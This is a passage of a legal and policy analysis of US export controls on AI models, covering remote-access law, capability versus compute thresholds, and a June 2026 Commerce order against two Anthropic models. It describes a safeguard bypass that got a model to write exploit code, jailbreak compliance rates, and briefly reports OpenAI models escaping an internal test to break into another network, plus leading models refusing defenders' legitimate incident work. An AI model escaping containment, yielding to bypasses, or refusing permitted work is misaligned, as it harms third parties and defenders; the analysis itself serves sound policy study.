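The Commerce Department's June 2026 order treated access to two hosted models as an export. Even when BIS does not consider remote access an export, other laws can apply. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that serving a customer in Iran could violate Treasury sanctions.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle the question by changing the statute. According to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the 2018 export-control law doesn't explicitly address remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS require licenses for it. The bill would apply when a foreign person uses a network to reach an item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location, and the Commerce Secretary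 determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. But the definition covers items of any kind, and closed weights on an American server are subject to the EAR. A German engineer in San Francisco who uses a model in a Virginia data center could need a license if the Secretary makes the finding and BIS writes a corresponding rule.

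The definition includes access on a "negligent basis", which could refer to the customer's negligence or the provider's. If it means the provider's, cloud companies would have to start checking customers' nationality, which BIS told them in 2009 they didn't need to do. Latham & Watkins describes a Senate version that mentions training models capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance. Cloud companies would have to apply that definition before the model exists, so they would have to guess what it will be capable of.

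The bill would not itself require anyone to get a license. BIS would still have to choose the items, destinations and review policies. Because the bill requires a finding of serious risk, Baker McKenzie, another law firm, infers that BIS might leave some cloud services uncovered.

The House passed an earlier version of H.R. 2683 in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, also submitted its text to the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to another bill. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the original bill in the Senate Banking Committee. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses remote use of chips indirectly, by licensing chip shipments to data centers.

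### Why a capability threshold leads to access

A compute threshold suits a control on weights. A training run produces the file of weights that the government wants to restrict, and the number of operations used to produce that file never changes. BIS followed this logic in 2025, when it controlled weights but put no new restrictions on using models remotely.

Capability thresholds are motivated by the concern that people abroad will become able to do something dangerous. Suppose an export control entry covers the weights of any model that completes 12 of 40 attack tasks, and an American company hosts a model that completes 20. A foreign criminal group can't get the weights, but it can open an account and spend $200 on tokens for each attempt at an attack. BIS would struggle to explain why it requires a license to export the weights but not to give foreign users access to the same dangerous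 capability.

Remote access through an account may not provide the same ability as the weights, because the company can refuse requests, keep logs, limit volume and close the account. A regulator should therefore test remote access with the safeguards on. If the model completes 20 tasks without safeguards and only one through an ordinary account, the weights need a license and the ordinary account does not. An account with the safeguards switched off should also need a license, because the customer can use it to complete all 20 tasks.

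This approach would reward companies for building good filters. Because tests of filters go out of date quickly, a license or exception for remote access would also need continuing conditions, such as logging, limits on bulk use, and a deadline for fixing known bypasses.

Checking customers is harder because, as R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, observes, an AI company usually knows a user's email and IP addresses but not the user's nationality. A virtual private network can disguise the user's location, and an American can pass the model's answers on to a foreigner. These are strong objections to a nationality rule for a product with hundreds of millions of users. They matter less for accounts without safeguards, which a company could limit to a few hundred vetted organizations.

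### Publishing the weights

Publication is the biggest gap in the EAR for a capability threshold, because the exclusion for published material can cover the act of publishing as well as later copying. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older official question-and-answer text, gives the example of a researcher who needs no license to send a manuscript to a foreign publisher, because the transaction itself will make the work public.

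By the same reasoning, a developer can upload weights for general release without a license, even if the model completes all 40 attack tasks. A developer that tries to be careful may be worse off, because material counts as published only if the public can pass it on without restriction. A release whose terms forbid sending copies to certain countries might not qualify.

BIS could add model weights to its existing exceptions to the rule that published material is not controlled, which cover some encryption software and gun files. Gun files are the closer precedent because machines use them directly, as they do model weights. However, an article on Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check their users, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging models one by one. A capability threshold could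 support that approach by requiring permission to publish only the few models that exceed it.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work once the weights are out, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are one possible chokepoint. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights. A government that controls chips can therefore limit how many people run such a model at once. It can't stop a single determined attacker, because two eight-chip servers, enough to hold the weights, would cost about $29 an hour at the earlier price of $1.80 per chip-hour.

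Regulators could also target websites that host models, but users can move copies elsewhere within hours. The remaining option is to apply controls before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. The US can require American developers to get a license, but it has little power over Chinese ones.

### Are weights speech?

Requiring a license to publish also raises a constitutional problem. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In the 1990s, the government required licenses to export encryption source code, including by posting it online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of another appeals court had found the licensing system unconstitutional,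 but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

Weights differ from source code in that nobody reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article on Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a good claim to be speech themselves and to receive strict scrutiny, the strongest protection.

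Under strict scrutiny, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. A capability threshold has an advantage here because it can exempt harmless models that a limit of 10^26 operations would cover. But a compute threshold does not depend on what a model can express, whereas a biology test may in effect measure whether the model can explain something dangerous, which a court could see as regulating content. A hacking test that checks whether an attack created a file on the target computer would be easier to defend, since it measures what the model's code does.

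Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it's unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The best-known protections of this kind come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. If the same rules applied to model weights, BIS might get 30 days to test a model and would then have to permit publication or persuade a judge to stop it.

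This would fit the risk fairly well, because a short delay before release does much less harm than an irreversible leak. But it would be a big change for BIS. The 2018 statute exempts the agency's decisions from ordinary judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. A secret threshold would also be difficult to defend before a judge deciding whether the government applied it fairly.

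### Whether an equivalent is already available

Even a lawful control achieves little if foreign buyers can get something just as good elsewhere. The 2018 statute states that controls by one country on widely available items are generally less effective. When BIS weighs controls on emerging technologies, it must consider foreign development and whether the control would limit the technology's spread.

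Part 768 of the EAR has a more formal test for items controlled for national security. Foreign availability exists when a country can in fact get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source, in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. One published copy of a model would meet the quantity condition because anyone can duplicate it, so the argument would be about whether the model's quality is comparable.

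Compute is a poor measure of whether a foreign model is as good as an American one, because the foreign developer may have matched the American model with far fewer operations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives DeepSeek as an example of a developer adapting to limited hardware. A capability test avoids this problem by giving both models the same tasks.

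In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. On those results, controlling the best American weights could still be useful despite DeepSeek's models.

When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it was tested against. Effective safeguards can limit what remote access adds to foreigners' capabilities. If an American model completed 24 of 40 attack tasks without safeguards but only one through an ordinary account, and a Chinese open-weight model completed 16, the American weights would add to what foreigners can already get, but an ordinary account would not.

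The best choice of what to control can change within months. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as the best open-weight model at hacking. That made any control on weights harder to justify, although it doesn't mean GLM-5.2 matches the best closed model. The quick assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July suggests that the government can repeat the comparison at each major release.

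An export control that compares American and foreign models would need a rule for close results. If the American model completes 24 tasks out of 40 and the foreign one 22, the gap is 5 percentage points, but the usual 95 percent interval for the true gap runs from about −17 to 27. With 400 tasks and the same success rates, it runs from about −2 to 12. Regulators might treat models as equivalent if the whole interval lies below 15 points, a standard these two would meet on the 400-task test but not on the 40-task one.

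Market share is a weaker substitute for such a test. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, and that in 2026 they made up about 61 percent of usage among the top models. Customers clearly find these models good enough for a lot of work, but they may also choose them because they are cheap, so high usage is weak evidence that the models can hack into a bank.

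### The case against controlling models at all

R Street makes a more basic objection, that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can track a chip by its serial number and visit the warehouse to confirm it is still there, but a hosted model involves no shipment to track and no foreign site to inspect. This objection is persuasive for consumer accounts and published weights, but less so for closed weights, which are stored in a few data centers where an operator can guard them.

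Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls also backfire. If the US government can cut off an American model overnight, foreign governments and companies have a reason to build on other models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think already build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that three years of chip controls failed to hold China back, and may have narrowed the gap by pushing Chinese developers to work more cheaply.

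A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese founders described export controls as the main constraint on their growth, ahead of money or engineers. This is evidence that chip controls can slow a rival, but not that controls on models would. Chips are also the kind of physical object that R Street has in mind.

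The best argument for controlling models is that a delay can be valuable even if the ability eventually spreads. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* argues that defenders need a better model than attackers, and need it first. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their software. Another article on Just Security accepts that controls may cause a delay, but doubts that they can succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world.

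The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. If they can fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 27 percent after three months and 57 percent after eight. If a comparable foreign model is three months away, a control on American weights gives defenders at most those three months. If nobody uses the time to fix flaws, the control brings no benefit, but it still reduces sales and annoys allies.

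The argument from delay also affects who should get a license. Many maintainers of widely used software are not American. The lead developer of curl, the program that Claude Mythos Preview examined for flaws, lives in Sweden. A control that excludes all foreigners would keep the better model from some of the defenders the control is supposed to help.

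## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The US government has only once used export controls to restrict AI models because of their capabilities. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. It had published no definition, test or passing score, so the case is weak evidence of how a written capability threshold would work and better evidence of how officials respond to a worrying result when no threshold has been written.

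### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software.

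The government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials the planned date several times and that they had not objected.

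Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior administration officials. The officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

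Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes its central requirement, that Anthropic apply for a license before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

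Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. AISI lost access while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of June 26, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". In a third letter, on June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 back online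 the next day.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions in the June 12 is-informed letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

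Neither provision fits the order well. BIS can use section 744.22(b) immediately, but that section concerns particular countries, and the order covered every country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of use, "without precedent". Section 4817 covers technologies rather than particular countries, but it sets out a process for identifying those technologies through interagency review and public notice. Four members of Congress later asked whether the department had followed that process.

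Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But because the order left Americans free to use the models, it would not have stopped a Chinese intelligence officer who used an American address to pass as a domestic customer. This weakens the argument that the order had to apply worldwide because such an officer could easily open an account through Canada. The worldwide reach also meant that the order covered Canadian programmers with no connection to any military.

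The order also treated using a model as an export, which conflicts with the ordinary reading of BIS's cloud advisory opinions. Writing before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* but thought its strength depended on what the government was trying to control. A control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. If the government was trying to block dangerous answers, a ban on all foreign access would be a precaution, and the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop them.

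Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter. As Harvard Law Review points out, the letter targeted the models themselves, named no controlled items that they could help someone develop, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses they enabled. Some of the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover cloud services, but the essay concludes that the Treasury's sanctions powers would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials".

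### How much the bypass mattered

Both sides agree that Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous that was.

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's summary. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The official also said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, which adds that people close to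 Anthropic dispute the official's account of the talks.

Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration the company reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

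Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code, but its June 30 post did. In that post, Anthropic also reported that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration for the one flaw that Fable 5 had exploited. It named eight of those models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

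If those results are right, an export control could not have kept this exploit from foreigners, because they could get it from a Chinese model. But a task that every model can do is too easy to show whether the bypass unlocked only routine work or everything Mythos 5 can do.

A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 completes and weaker models don't. If a tester applied Amazon's technique to 20 such tasks and Fable 5 completed none, its true success rate on such tasks would very likely be below 14 percent, because a model with a higher rate would fail all 20 less than one time in 20. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities, but does not describe a test like this.

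The government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so its safeguards were the only thing keeping those abilities from the general public. An official who learned on a Thursday night that someone had bypassed them could not have known by Friday how much the bypass exposed. I think this justifies an urgent investigation, and perhaps a short pause. I find it harder to see why it justified an order with no end date that also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and whose abilities the bypass had not changed.

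### The new filter and CAISI's test

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI model that watches for dangerous requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores, number of attempts or description of CAISI's method.

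This test assessed safeguards, not whether the underlying model exceeded some level of hacking ability, and neither Anthropic nor Commerce has described any change in that ability before the license requirement ended. CAISI's reported view of the old safeguards is also awkward for the government, because they were in place when Lutnick signed the order. Both positions could hold if the old filters were strong in general but had one serious gap. A published result could have shown whether they did.

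The fix may have had little effect on what an attacker could do. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless that model's safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer.

Anthropic admits that the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. For example, if customers sent a million coding requests a day and 50 of them used Amazon's technique, blocking 99 percent of the 50 would leave about one success every two days. If the filter also flagged an additional one in every 200 harmless requests, it would block about 5,000 more of them a day.

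Many of those 5,000 would come from people trying to repair software. The security researcher Katie Moussouris wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders faced this problem the next month, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because the leading US models kept refusing, according to a letter from five senators published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026).

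### What another developer could have learned

News Times reports that Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. At the end of June, another AI company trying to determine whether its next model would need a license would therefore have had to infer the standard from public interviews and posts on X.

One possible standard is that a model needs a license if somebody can get around its safeguards and obtain a working exploit. By Anthropic's count, at least eight other models, including two from OpenAI, could produce the exploit, but no similar order against any of them has been reported. Another possible standard is whether the underlying model is unusually good at hacking. But then the license requirement should have applied from June 9, when Anthropic released the models, and a new filter should not have ended it on June 30.

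Public statements also differed on what would lift the order. On June 12 an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the bypass. After the withdrawal, Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

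| When | Who | Condition for easing the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Official quoted by Axios | The government strengthens its own systems |
| June 13 | Sacks | Anthropic fixes the bypass |
| June 26 | Lutnick, for Mythos 5 only | Safeguards deal with the risk of diversion |
| After June 30 | Lutnick | The model has "alignment" with US interests |

These conditions call for different evidence, because a company can show that it has blocked a technique but not that the NSA's networks are ready. Lutnick also noted on June 26 that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. In its June 30 post, Anthropic promised early government access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. It isn't clear how much these promises counted toward the withdrawal, or whether a company that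 fixed its filters but refused to provide computing power would get the same result.

There was no regular way to contest the finding. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license, but an application would not test whether the order was right. Anthropic instead contested the finding by negotiating, starting with video meetings and a visit by its technical staff to the Commerce Department on June 15. That worked fairly quickly for a company valued at more than $900 billion, but a startup with ten employees probably could not have got the same meetings.

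### Congress and the courts

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what would lead it to restore access. They wanted answers by June 26.

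The five senators wrote on August 3, after the order had ended, and gave the administration 30 days to answer. They asked how it would tell an isolated bypass from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, and how it would treat developers with comparable models alike. They also asked what legal authority officials have to demand changes to a model under threat of an export control. The last question is a good one because BIS's letter imposed a license requirement, while officials had asked for a repair or a withdrawal.

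The Commerce Department does not appear to have answered either letter in public. It came closest on July 14, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job.

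Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and said that none was required. BIS normally needs formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy Departments to decide a license application, but not to issue an is-informed letter. That answers the House members' question for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain how the department could also rely on section 4817 without following the process set out there.

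*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the order a step toward objective standards for the whole government. When asked about public rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." The framework the administration finished in August was still secret in mid-October.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software for lawyers relies on Anthropic's models, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company asked a judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

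Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export or whether section 744.22(b) can support a worldwide order. The government can still rely on both theories. An order that lasts a few weeks may seriously harm a customer and still end before a judge rules on the main questions.

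### GPT-5.6 and the charge of singling out

The order came during another dispute between Anthropic and the administration. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government chose Anthropic's models rather than other companies', which led some people to suspect that Anthropic was being targeted.

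The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. In August, a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither decision concerned the export order. The rulings make the suspicion understandable, but they don't establish why Lutnick signed the letter.

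OpenAI's experience is some evidence against it. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had asked it to do so after seeing a preview. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said the government's reviews were not sustainable. It reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July.

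So the administration did press another leading developer to limit a powerful new model. Officials say they first asked Anthropic for voluntary action too, and used the export order only after Amodei refused. That could explain why Anthropic got a letter and the other developer did not, but not why GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, stayed on sale throughout.

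Kessler's July testimony supports the critics who doubt that review under the June executive order is really voluntary. He told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the order.

### A rule for bypasses

The administration's defenders have a strong point about speed, since the administration went from the first calls to an order in about a day. No compute threshold could have prompted the order, because Fable 5's training compute was the same on June 12 as on June 9. Compute could not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, since they are the same underlying model. The 2025 compute rule put no new limits on remote access, so it would not have changed what foreign customers could do with Fable 5.

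Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) adds that the government acted much as Amodei had proposed in an essay published that month. He had argued that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks in one of four areas, including cybersecurity. Amazon was a third party, and as an investor in Anthropic it had little reason to exaggerate a problem that could hurt the company. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, and Rozenshtein describes the letter as "standardless".

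A capability threshold for weights would not have prompted the order either. If CAISI had tested the model without safeguards before release, Amazon's discovery would not have changed the model's score, because it was new evidence about the safeguards. Even a well-written control on remote access has to allow for such discoveries.

A rule would do this if it kept ordinary accounts open as long as the developer fixed any serious bypass by a deadline. Under that rule, Amazon's report would have given Anthropic a deadline to fix Fable 5 and would not have affected Mythos 5. It also would not have mentioned nationality, the condition that turned a restriction on foreigners into a shutdown for everyone.

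The deadline should depend on how serious the bypass is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that scores a bypass on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 5. Based on Anthropic's description, Amazon's bypass might get 1 each for added ability and breadth, but 5 each for ease of use and ease of discovery, because it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. The total would be 12 out of 20, which sounds moderately serious.

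Adding the scores is a mistake, though, because a bypass that gives attackers no new ability is harmless however easy it is to use. That ability should come first, and a tester can measure it by comparing the bypassed model with the best open-weight model on the same tasks. CAISI or an outside laboratory should run the test, because if the companies drafting the scale ran it, they would be grading their own products.

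Officials would still need a power to suspend access at once, because a later fix can't undo the damage if someone uses a bypass to break into a hospital's computers. But the developer of a hosted model can look for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study bypasses, so it could have searched the data from the model's first three days for other people using Amazon's technique. Building the new filter, testing it and getting the order lifted took a little over two weeks. Keeping the model online for that long would probably be acceptable if a bypass only reproduces what Haiku 4.5 can do, but the government would be right to want the model offline the same evening if a bypass gives any customer the full abilities of Mythos 5.

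## Using compute and capability together, and revising the line

A drafter can use both 10^26 operations and 12 tasks out of 40 in one entry, as long as the entry specifies which measure brings a model to the government's attention and which one decides whether the company needs a license.

### Four ways to combine them

With a compute filter, training compute determines which models are tested, and the test results determine which ones need a license. Heim proposed this order for AI safety rules in 2024, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends it too. Heim favors it partly because a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, while a very large training run is a reason for caution whatever the test covers.

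A rebuttable presumption also starts from compute, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who needs a license for any model over the line unless they show that it is harmless. The EU's AI Act uses such a presumption for its safety duties, and BIS already has one for chips. When a factory makes certain advanced chips for a designer that lacks approved or authorized status, it must presume that they are controlled data-center chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A presumption for model weights could work the same way, with developers using a CAISI test to rebut it.

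Under a capability override, a model below the compute line still needs a license if it turns out to be dangerous. The AI Act also has a version of this, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as an alternative to testing only the models above a compute line.

Finally, BIS could let compute alone determine who must apply for a license and use test results only to decide the application. This follows Heim's distinction between a law's scope and its requirements. Heim wants scope to depend on something easy to measure and known in advance, so that companies can tell whether the law covers them. Test results and how a developer releases the model can then influence what the law requires. Heim was not writing about export licenses, but the distinction fits them well because BIS already treats whether a company needs a license separately from whether it gets one.

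### Illustration: 100 invented models

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A compute line flags 30 of the 100, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A capability test classifies models correctly 90 percent of the time, whether they are dangerous or harmless.

If CAISI tests only the 30 flagged models, it correctly identifies 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 of the dangerous ones on average, and mistakes 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 of the harmless ones for dangerous. If it tests all 100, it identifies 9 of the 10 dangerous models on average, but also mistakes 9 of the 90 harmless ones for dangerous. Half of the resulting licenses are then unnecessary, because harmless models are so much more common.

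Two of the other designs need an extra assumption. For the presumption, half of the developers in each group ask for a test and the rest accept the license requirement. For the override, CAISI tests the 30 flagged models and 10 more from under the line. Because it has good leads, those 10 include one of the two dangerous models under the line.

The last column adds up the costs. A needless license counts as 1, a missed dangerous model as 10, and a test as 0.1.

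| Design | Tests | Needless licenses | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | 0 | 22 | 2 | 42 |
| Compute filter, then a test | 30 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 33 |
| Presumption that developers can rebut | 15 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 38 |
| Compute filter with a capability override | 40 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 26 |
| Compute line, with tests only in license decisions | 30 | 22 | 2.8 | 53 |
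| Test every model | 100 | 9 | 1 | 29 |

Adding a test to the compute line removes about 20 needless licenses, but the test also wrongly clears 0.8 of the 8 dangerous models above the line. If a missed model were 30 times as bad as a needless license, the compute line alone would do less total harm than the line plus the test (82 against 89, counting each needless license as 1).

Using tests only in license decisions looks worst, but the total of 53 is probably too harsh. BIS would grant about 20 of the 22 harmless developers their licenses, and waiting a month for approval harms a developer much less than being refused. Only this design lets BIS attach conditions to a license for a model that narrowly passes.

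The override does best here only because the leads are good. If CAISI picks the 10 extra models at random, it usually misses both dangerous models under the line, and the total rises to about 33, the same as for the filter alone. Leads might come from public benchmark scores, a company's advertising, or researchers who have tried the model.

The figures also slightly understate how well testing every model would work. Most harmless small models probably fall far below the passing score, which makes them easy to classify. If the test correctly classified 98 percent of harmless models under the compute line, testing every model would flag fewer than 4 harmless models instead of 9, and its total cost would fall to about 24, the lowest of any option.

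Testing every model would mean testing far more than 100, because developers constantly publish adapted versions of one another's work, and a capability entry with no filter would cover all of them. With 10 dangerous models among 10,000, a test that is right 90 percent of the time finds 9 of them and flags 999 harmless ones. At that scale, even a crude filter is useful if it keeps the dangerous models in. But as developers learn to do more with less compute, more dangerous models fall below any fixed compute threshold. If only 5 of the 10 are above it, applying the same test after the filter finds at most 4.5, and even a perfect test would find only 5.

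### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a hybrid of this kind. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

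A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that line, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, but the Act sets no passing score, so a developer cannot know beforehand what evidence would succeed.

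The override works in the other direction. The Commission can designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven things for it to consider:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
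- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered users

Only the evaluation results directly measure what a model can do. The two criteria about users make sense in a product safety law, because a fault in a popular model affects more people. They would not suit an export control, since a model with no customers is just as useful to whoever steals it. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the decision.

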